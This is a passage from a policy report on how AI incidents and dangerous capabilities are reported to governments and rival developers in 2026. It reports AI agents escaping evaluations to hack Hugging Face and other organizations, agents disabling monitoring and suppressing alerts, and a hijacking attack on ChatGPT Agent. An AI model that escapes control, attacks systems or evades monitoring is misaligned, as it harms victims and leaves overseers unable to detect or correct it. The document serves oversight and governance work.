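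No reporting deadline, whether in force or enacted but not yet in force, would have made OpenAI announce the incident sooner. Even if the incident had qualified under every law, the deadlines counted from July 20 would have been July 23 under the New York and Illinois rules, July 25 under the European code and August 4 in California. The obstacle was detection. A 72-hour deadline counted from the end of the attack would have expired on July 16, four days before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

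OpenAI might have known sooner. By July 16 it could read that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, and it knew that it had been running hacking agents. These facts do not seem enough to support a reasonable belief under New York's rule, because many other people were running capable agents that week, though the rule could be read more strictly, which would have put the deadline at July 19. Still, the announcement gave every frontier developer a good reason to check its logs, and if OpenAI had made the connection at once, it would have known four days earlier.

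The European code does more than the state laws to encourage that kind of check. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the code's signatories must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. The state laws require developers to publish a way to contact them. They also let the public report incidents to the state, so a victim like Hugging Face could file its own report. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, even though the victim may be the first to know.

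The state laws otherwise leave detection to each developer's own framework and set no minimum standard for monitoring. The US rules on medical data breaches offer a stronger model, because they treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organization would have known of it with reasonable diligence. A similar clause in the AI laws would stop a developer from postponing its reporting deadline by not looking for incidents, without punishing it for one nobody could reasonably have noticed.

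#### The Australian Medicare portal

An incident involving an OpenAI agent and the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened in June. OpenAI discovered it in August and told the Australian government on September 10. Detection took between one and three months, and notification took another 10 to 40 days. A legal deadline could have shortened the second delay.

OpenAI notified officials on September 10. If the incident had qualified for a report, a 72-hour limit from discovery would have expired between August 4 and September 3, so officials would have heard at least one week and perhaps five weeks earlier. Under the European code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, the notice would have come 5 to 35 days earlier. California's 15-day limit might have made no difference, because the notice met it if OpenAI made the discovery after August 26.

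Even with a shorter deadline, the warning would have gone to the wrong place. The American laws direct reports to American officials, and neither California's list of permitted recipients nor Illinois's includes a foreign government. An emergency office in Sacramento could have received a timely report about the Medicare portal while the people who run the portal knew nothing. For an incident that crosses a border, a duty to notify the owner of the affected system would do more good than a shorter deadline for telling a state agency. The federal guidance of October 2026 recommends such notice but does not require it.

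#### Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, some as far back as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) put the number of organizations at three. The public learned of the earliest test between 91 and 120 days after it took place.

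That total cannot show whether a deadline would have helped. If Anthropic found the breaches in the last days of July, all the delay was in detection and its disclosure was prompt by any legal standard. If it knew in May, a 72-hour rule would have brought disclosure forward by two months or more. Slow detection is plausible because the logs of a hacking test are supposed to show a model breaking into computers. If the test was set up wrongly and the computers are real, the logs may look like an ordinary successful run until someone checks the addresses.

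Better test procedures could fix that, though a deadline cannot. Before a run, staff can confirm that the environment has no route to the internet, and afterward an automatic check can look for contact with any address outside the test. Both measures cost little compared with a hacking evaluation, and they would have shortened the seven to nine days that OpenAI needed in July.

Deadlines are harder to apply when an outside evaluator runs the test, because its staff may be the first to see that something has gone wrong. Google and Meta had their own incidents in tests run with Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. The state laws count from what the developer discovers or learns, and do not say whether a contractor's knowledge counts as the developer's. A court might decide that it does, but developers should not rely on that. The simplest solution is a contract that requires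 the evaluator to tell the developer within hours about any contact with an outside system.

### A short notice and a full report

A company knows little in the first days of an incident, and the people who could write a good report are also needed to stop the damage. Lawmakers can wait for one complete report, or ask for a short notice at once and the rest later.

OpenAI in effect followed the second course. It published a summary on July 21, and the technical report came on August 26, along with outside investigations by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. In the meantime, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that nobody outside OpenAI could yet answer, such as how hard the test environment was to escape from, how OpenAI detected the breach, whether it had seen similar behavior before, and whether any of the harm was still going on. If the law had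 required only one complete report, whenever it was ready, officials would have heard nothing for five weeks. A 15-day deadline for that report would have fallen on August 4, three weeks before OpenAI published its full account.

The European code combines both stages. After the first report, a signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI's August report would have met this schedule easily. Officials do not have to choose between an early report and an accurate one, because each part of the information is due about when the company could reasonably have it.

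Arnold and Llerena also support a simple notice first, with a thorough report after the event or on request, when rapid reporting would interfere with containing the damage. But they think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have a more relaxed timetable overall. That is right for the full report but doubtful for the notice, because OpenAI still had to contain its agents when it identified them on July 20, and officials could not judge whether the matter was urgent until they knew about it.

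The objection to early notices is that they will often be wrong. A company may name the wrong model, misjudge the number of victims or report an incident that turns out to be a software fault, and its lawyers will worry about such errors. The state laws already offer some protection. They prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt those a developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. They also let a developer amend its report when it learns more.

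The state reports are short enough to serve as first notices, but a developer does not have to say whether the incident is still going on, whose systems are affected or whom to call, all of which an official would need to know in the first hour. The developer must instead explain why the incident meets the legal definition, which is the part that takes longest to write and could safely wait.

The second stage is missing. Amending a report is optional, so a developer could send California a few sentences on the fifteenth day and never add to them, and SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services an express power to demand more. New York could correct this more easily. Its office can add reporting requirements, and that power expressly covers information from after a critical safety incident, so the office could require a full report without new legislation.

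## Voluntary warnings to governments

When a model has a dangerous ability that has not yet caused harm, officials usually learn of it only if the developer lets them. By late 2026 developers could do this in three ways: give the model to government testers, notify an agency when the model crossed a threshold in the company's own safety policy, or let outside evaluators test it and publish their findings.

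### Government testing before release

According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, Anthropic and OpenAI made the first American testing agreements in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Under the terms outlined in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators can learn little about whether a model could write an attack program if it refuses to write one. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. By May, CAISI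 had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but it did not name the models.

The announcement mentions "information-sharing" only in general terms and describes no duty on a developer to pass on what its own staff have found. Still, testers with access to a model can discover a danger the company has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 CAISI staff found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's protections at first made the flaws look useless to an attacker, but the testers then combined them with a hijacking attack, which makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

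OpenAI apparently did not know about those flaws, so a promise to warn the government would not have revealed them. But the timing was poor, because CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked and did its attack testing on the released product, by which time customers may already have been exposed.

The British institute works in much the same way, and it has helped OpenAI test the company's safeguards against biological misuse by trying to get past them. A bad result from either institute gives officials time to prepare and gives the developer a reason to wait, though the developer decides whether to do so.

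### The 30-day window

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a separate form of early access for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the NSA uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. The order requires confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for this access. It also states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or approval for new models.

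The White House abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical draft of the order in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). That draft allowed a review of up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The companies' objection is understandable, because a 90-day review could have lasted longer than a model's time at the frontier. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in early 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A 30-day review takes up about three-fifths of that 49-day gap.

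The government's 30 days of early access are counted back from a planned release to partners, which is a bigger limitation than the length. If a developer keeps a model for its own engineers, there is no planned release, and early access never begins. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran a model of that kind. The threshold also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI's agreements suit that case better because they cover national security risks generally.

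| Arrangement | Who sees the model | When | Can the government stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | Before and after public release | No |
| UK AISI agreements | The institute's staff | As agreed with each developer, often before release | No |
| June 2026 order | Federal agencies, if the NSA's director designates the model | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No |

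Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary in form but points to the substantial machinery behind it, including the classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. A company that wants federal contracts may find a strong request from the NSA hard to refuse. The White House kept the framework confidential, so outsiders could not judge how much pressure it allowed. Twenty-eight organizations from across the political spectrum asked for its publication on September 9. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay secret but argues that the public should know the standards and structure of the review. The groups also fear that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

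### Promises to notify

Testing agreements let officials examine a model. A company can also promise to notify officials of its own conclusions about a model, which could reach them sooner than test results. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared existing notification promises and found that only two of the five largest American developers had made one.

Anthropic had promised to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, the baseline on the company's scale of AI Safety Levels. Google DeepMind made a weaker promise to "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". It applied only if a model reached one of the company's critical capability levels and posed "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and if sharing would help make frontier AI safer. The institute found no comparable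 promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

Google's conditions allow it to stay silent in many cases. A company that believes its safeguards work has no "unmitigated" risk to report, even though an outside tester would want to check whether that belief is justified. Anthropic's promise applied earlier, once a model needed stronger protections, even if the company had already put them in place. But it set no deadline and did not specify what the notice had to contain. By the time the institute compared the policies, the promise had also become much less useful as a warning. Anthropic had applied its stronger ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so officials would have learned little from a notice that a later model also exceeded ASL-2.

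Companies can rewrite these policies at any time. Google kept its sentence on warning governments when it last revised its framework, but it was not obliged to. The legal status of such a promise also depends on which document contains it. Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California's SB 53, separate from its own policy. The blogger thezvi criticizes this as one submission for the law and a different one "for real". If a promise to notify the government appears only in the company's own policy, California may be unable to enforce it under SB 53, though it could still argue that a broken promise misled the public.

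OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, in some cases, internal models that might evade its oversight. This scope is sensible after the July attack. But a framework for assessing such risks does not by itself ensure that anyone outside the company sees the assessment.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access like an employee's. Bank regulators similarly place examiners in large banks. Anthropic makes this comparison itself but admits it is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Unlike bank examiners, who answer to a public authority, the AI evaluators work under contracts with the companies they assess.

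Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea on September 12, 2026, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, since the evaluators may also work for its competitors. The METR team keeps its work separate even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

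METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents or safety practices even if Anthropic's management objects, though the company can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms are much better than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly sought. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

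Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. The company plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in that tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

Publication is also a poor way to deliver an urgent warning. If an evaluator finds that a model can design a dangerous pathogen, a detailed public report may help people who would misuse it, and a redacted one may omit details that officials need. The evaluator would need permission to warn CAISI or another agency privately within hours. The terms that CNA reports cover publication but not private warnings to the government.

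OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On November 16, it signed agreements with four organizations, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, examined in detail:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will assess whether training rewarded subversion of safeguards, whether strong tests elicit it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would give it away.
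- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. It had asked for a broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI could keep a finding from the public even without giving OpenAI a veto. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That protection matters, but readers would learn only that something was missing. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders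 know least about.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to OpenAI's Slack messages, the company limits whom they can talk to, and none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why, after Altman's public promise, the negotiations were happening at all. He was one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration. Whatever the merits of those dismissals, they could make remaining staff more cautious with the new assessors.

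The small number of evaluators is another constraint. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. Adding more evaluators will take time, as Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers.

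The White House accord of September 29 extended a weaker version of the same idea to six companies. Each signatory agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The accord has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company chooses who examines it and how.

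Under the accord, auditors report to the board committee. This has some value because the committee can learn of a finding that a chief executive would rather ignore, but the finding can stay inside the company. None of the four commitments is a promise to warn a government. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed that Congress make embedded evaluators one of five elements of frontier AI legislation.

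### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It kept the model from general release and gave access to about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, through a program called Project Glasswing.

The first month's results justified the alarm. According to R&D World, Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Across all the partners, the model identified more than 10,000 previously unknown critical or high-severity flaws. It could also write working attacks on its own, so an attacker with the same model could have used those flaws before anyone repaired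 them.

Who in government heard first is much less clear. R&D World's account names the companies that received the model but no official or agency that Anthropic briefed. Anthropic already had its agreement with CAISI, so government testers may well have seen Mythos before April, but CAISI's announcement in May did not identify the models it had tested. The order that can be established is therefore partial:

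| Date in 2026 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| April | Anthropic discloses the model's abilities and gives access to selected partners |
| May 5 | CAISI announces agreements with three more developers |
| Late May | The White House postpones an order on early access |
| June 2 | Trump signs the order, and Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organizations |
| August | The White House finalises the early-access framework |

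The government's main response came five to nine weeks after the disclosure. R&D World credits the launch of Mythos and other powerful models with shaping the June order. Besides providing for early access, the order gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. It also sought to get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These were sensible targets because Anthropic's first partners were mostly companies that could already afford good security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). Their support is unsurprising, since the order was voluntary and had a much shorter window than the draft.

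If the order had existed in April, the government could have had Mythos for up to 30 days before the partners. That would have let the NSA test the model and help choose who received it next, but it could also have delayed Mozilla's repairs by as much as a month. Early access for officials is worth that delay only if they use the time to secure systems that the partners would not reach, or to keep the model away from a partner that cannot protect it.

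Mythos is the best evidence that a company will warn the outside world early, but the warning also benefited Anthropic. Announcing that a model is too good at hacking to release advertises the model, and it brought Anthropic closer to some of the world's largest technology companies. Disclosing a failure of control has no such benefit. The public heard about Anthropic's misconfigured tests, which also date back to April, only in late July. Slow detection may explain that delay, but officials should still expect to hear about capabilities sooner than about accidents.

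### Whether companies will be candid

The case for relying on voluntary warnings assumes that the company will recognize the danger, expect officials to keep the information confidential, not expect punishment for sharing it, and trust officials to do something useful with it. If any of these assumptions fails, the warning may come late or leave out the important part. The evidence from 2026 counts most against the assumption that companies do not expect punishment.

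#### Recognizing the danger

Companies often learn of problems late, as OpenAI did in July. California alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A company whose monitoring can fail in that way may tell the government in good faith that nothing is wrong.

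Government testing and embedded evaluators help here because they don't depend on the company's understanding. They help most when outsiders can choose what to look for. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run and the access the company has agreed to.

#### Confidentiality

Companies have fairly good reason to expect governments to keep their warnings confidential, given the June order's nondisclosure terms and the states' public records exemptions. But information shared with CAISI may reach other agencies or the White House, since the center brings in evaluators from other agencies and White House officials have reportedly asked its staff for informal reports.

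Wider sharing inside the government makes both leaks and useful action more likely. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to combine classified intelligence with model testing do not yet exist in usable form, and that distributing the information may prove harder than gathering it. State rules have a similar problem. California and Illinois list who may receive an incident report from state officials, and neither list includes the owners of vulnerable systems. This restriction reassures companies that report, but it might keep the warning from people who need it.

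#### Punishment

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Much of the case relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. The complaint cites the company's statement to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). Bonta also cites the October report about disabled monitoring and later OpenAI research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

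Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI in October, so the company may have been required to supply the count of 80. The published research was voluntary, and lawyers at other AI companies will notice that it appears in the complaint. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found.

The financial threat is hard to estimate. California seeks up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation, so if a court counted each of the 80 cases once, each defendant would owe up to $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. The state also seeks OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order changing its practices, either of which could cost far more.

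The suit gives companies a reason to be open as well. Bonta accuses OpenAI of a "lack of transparency" and says this has kept the full extent of its violations unknown. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI did, so silence would not have kept OpenAI out of court and might have made its position worse. Fear of litigation is therefore strongest for incidents that nobody outside the company can see, such as an agent that disables an internal monitor and does nothing further. Regulators can learn about many of these only from the company.

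American aviation deals with this problem by having one agency receive reports and another impose penalties. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and hazards confidentially to NASA, which has run the system since 1976 and removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may not use these reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. It generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days. The frontier AI laws do not separate the two roles. In Illinois, the attorney general receives incident reports directly and can also sue over violations.

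Parts of the aviation system would not transfer to AI. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but a report about a new hacking ability in an unreleased model would point to one of about five companies, even if the agency removed the names. Because the aviation system excludes accidents, an event like the Hugging Face attack would also get no protection. The rule for lesser events could still work. A state could promise not to use a voluntary report of a near miss against the company that sent it, but remain free to prove the same facts from other evidence.

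#### Trust that officials will act

The Mythos case is encouraging because a disclosure led to an executive order within about two months. The capacity of the governments receiving warnings is less encouraging. CAISI is short of money, and by November it had no permanent leader, only months after Chris Fall was appointed director. Testing can also create risks. OpenAI disclosed that its models, running with reduced safeguards, had reached the public internet during cyber evaluations run by outside testers, including one by the UK AI Security Institute. A developer deciding whether to hand over a model with reduced safeguards has to consider how well the tester can contain it.

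Developers disagree about how much power the agency receiving a warning should have. OpenAI proposed in June that CAISI should evaluate frontier models before release under a legal mandate, but without the power to block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan observes that this requirement would be weak if CAISI lacked the staff to keep up with releases. Anthropic proposed a system modeled on the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. A government with that power could act on a warning immediately, but a company would have more to lose by sending one, which is a good reason to combine any such power with testing that does not rely on the company's own account of its model.

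## Warnings to rival developers at home and abroad

A warning to the government lets officials prepare, but only other developers can check their own unreleased models for the same danger. American companies have one established way to warn each other, which was built for regular exchange and has no published procedure for emergencies. They have little more than a promise between the American and Chinese governments to help them reach a developer in China.

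### The Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what they could share, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All the members signed in March 2025, and sharing is voluntary. When Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026, the members were the same six companies that took part in the first phase. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories of information:

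- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) or poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. Members might share an attacker's identity, methods or technical traces.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Examples include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and a model's ability to act autonomously.

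A model that can break into well-defended networks, but has done so only in tests, falls in the third category, so the agreement covers a finding that the state reporting laws do not cover.

Only part of the process for sending a notice is public. Before a company sends one, someone there has to decide that the finding fits a category and that the company is willing to share it. The Forum supplies legal and technical arrangements meant to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, and brings together the teams at each company that work on the problem. Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all tied to safety or security, such as testing models, repairing weaknesses and preparing incident plans. The full text of the agreement is not public, according to the forum comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders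 cannot tell how the members would enforce those limits.

Members have used the agreement to share information about security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. In May, the Forum said the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but this is its own assessment, and it gave no figures. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were sharing ways to detect distillation by Chinese companies, according to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting. Distillation means training a model to imitate another model's answers.

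These examples are weak evidence that a company would tell its rivals about a dangerous capability. All the members lose when an outsider copies their models or finds a jailbreak that works on several of them, so each gains from pooling what it knows. But a company that reports a new capability shows its competitors how far ahead it is, and most of the benefit goes to them and to the public.

The agreement also does not seem to include a channel for urgent warnings. The Forum's May brief describes no deadline for a warning, no contact who answers at night and no duty to reply. Staff at the six companies may well have one another's phone numbers, but that depends on who knows whom.

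### Cross-tests and talks among the leading labs

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behavior, and on August 27 both published the results. Each company ran its own internal tests through the other's developer interface, with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that they were good at protecting their developers' hidden instructions but refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

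The exercise is a useful precedent because each company let a direct competitor look for faults in its models and publish them. But it came late as a warning, because every model tested was already on the market and OpenAI released GPT-5 between the tests and the publication. A repeat on the same terms in 2026 would have missed the model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not released it. Commercial disputes can also interfere with such tests. In early August 2025, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaching its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, though Anthropic said that access for safety tests would continue.

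Tests of unreleased models would give earlier warning, but each company would have to show a competitor its next product. An outside evaluator could avoid this by running both companies' tests on both companies' models and telling each side only what it needs to fix.

Much less is public about contacts among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in autumn 2026. The remark by OpenAI's lobbyist, Chris Lehane, about their joint safety work confirms that they were talking, but not that they exchanged findings about unreleased models or agreed to call one another in an emergency. The regular meetings promised in the White House accord would include SpaceXAI and Nvidia, which are not Forum members, but leave out Amazon and Microsoft.

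### What a hotline would need

The companies could add an urgent warning line to the Forum's agreement at little cost. It would need named contacts, a way to authenticate messages, a graded format, rules on forwarding warnings, and a log.

Each company would name a few people from its security or safety teams who take turns on call and can reach someone with the authority to stop a training run. Regular test calls would show which contacts have changed jobs. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 carries a test message every hour.

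Companies need to authenticate warnings because a false alarm could make a competitor halt an expensive training run, and software can now imitate a colleague's voice. They could exchange cryptographic keys in person and confirm each message by calling back on a number agreed in advance. The line should also run on equipment that the companies' own AI agents cannot reach. OpenAI's agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and agents with that ability might suppress a warning about themselves.

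A fixed form would let tired staff send a useful message before anyone has written a report. They would fill in the type of event, whether the danger is continuing, how confident they are, what the recipient should check and when to expect the next message. They should also be able to use the form to ask questions. If every frontier developer had received the Hugging Face attackers' traces on July 16 with the question "Is this yours?", OpenAI might have recognized its own agents that day.

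The companies could label their warnings using the Traffic Light Protocol, which cybersecurity teams already use to control how messages are passed on. Only the individuals who receive a message marked red may see it. Recipients of an amber message may share it within their organization, and with clients who need it to protect themselves. A hotline would need an additional rule on telling governments. Once New York's law takes effect, a message that a company's agents are attacking someone could give that company the "reasonable belief" that starts the law's 72-hour reporting deadline, so its contacts could not promise to keep every warning to themselves.

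Both companies, and preferably a third party such as the Forum, would keep a time-stamped copy of every message and reply. Investigators could then establish who knew what and when, and the companies could show that they had discussed safety and not prices. The companies' lawyers may object because a court could order the companies to hand over the log, and California's suit already relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. Staff might avoid the log by phoning and writing nothing down. To discourage this, the agreement could count a warning as delivered only when it is in the log.

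### One warning at three levels of detail

A warning detailed enough to help a rival find a dangerous capability may also help the rival build it. Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model can break into company networks unaided. The developer could tell its rivals that it has found something, what it has found, or how the ability arose.

| Level | Hypothetical message | How it helps a rival prevent harm | How it helps a rival copy the ability |
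| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Something was found | "An unreleased model has crossed our hacking threshold. Check yours before wider internal use." | It can rerun its hacking tests and restrict internal access | It learns that the ability is achievable |
| What it is | "It entered 14 of 20 simulated company networks, mostly through unknown flaws in remote-access software." | It can build a matching test and search its logs for the same behavior | It has a target and a score to beat |
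| How it arose | "The ability appeared after we rewarded the model for software repairs lasting several days, and grew once copies could share notes." | It can check whether its planned training would do the same, and change it | It has much of the recipe |

Even the first message can help a rival, because a company will spend more on a line of research once it knows that another company has succeeded. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but described the training only in outline. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a comparable model four months later. DeepSeek had probably started earlier and could study the public product, so the news alone does not explain its speed. A first message about hacking would now reveal little, because Anthropic's disclosure of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had already shown that models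 with dangerous hacking abilities were possible. A message about an ability that nobody expected would reveal more.

The second message is much more useful for safety. A rival whose model breaks into two of 20 similar networks probably has some time, while one whose model breaks into 12 should act at once. But the comparison works only if both companies run roughly the same test, and sending the test is risky. Developers train models by rewarding success on tasks that a computer can grade, so a good hacking test can also be used to train a model to hack. The sender could share the test only with the rival's evaluation staff or have an outside tester run it.

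The third message could prevent the most harm, because a rival could avoid creating the ability, but it also gives away a trade secret. The Forum's limits on use would forbid training a model to be better at hacking, but researchers who have read the message will still know what it said when they choose their next project. One of the nine permitted purposes is safety research that enables "independent capability and safety evaluations", and a company could argue that this covers reproducing the ability to study it.

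Under a reasonable rule, a developer would send the first message to every member within hours, in wording lawyers have approved in advance, and the second to named security and evaluation staff soon afterward. The third should normally go to a government tester or an outside evaluator, which fits the proposal by Kolt and colleagues to reserve training details for governments. The evaluator could compare the recipe with a rival's training plans and tell the rival only whether they are dangerously similar. METR has staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its Anthropic team keeps its work separate, so METR would need new terms to make such a comparison.

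When an agent has already escaped, the sender should immediately share details such as the addresses the agent is using or the accounts it has taken over, because they help a rival block it and are of little use for building another such agent. The exception is an unrepaired software flaw, which the sender should report first to the company that makes the software.

### The US–China incident channel

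No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, and the members' best-known joint effort targets Chinese companies that copy their models. A warning to a lab in China would therefore probably have to go through governments.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a route for such warnings during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. According to the American fact sheet, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives nearly the same account in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), but calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", places the next exchange in November and promises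 a channel for "AI incidents". The American fact sheet also says that the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which does not appear in the Chinese list.

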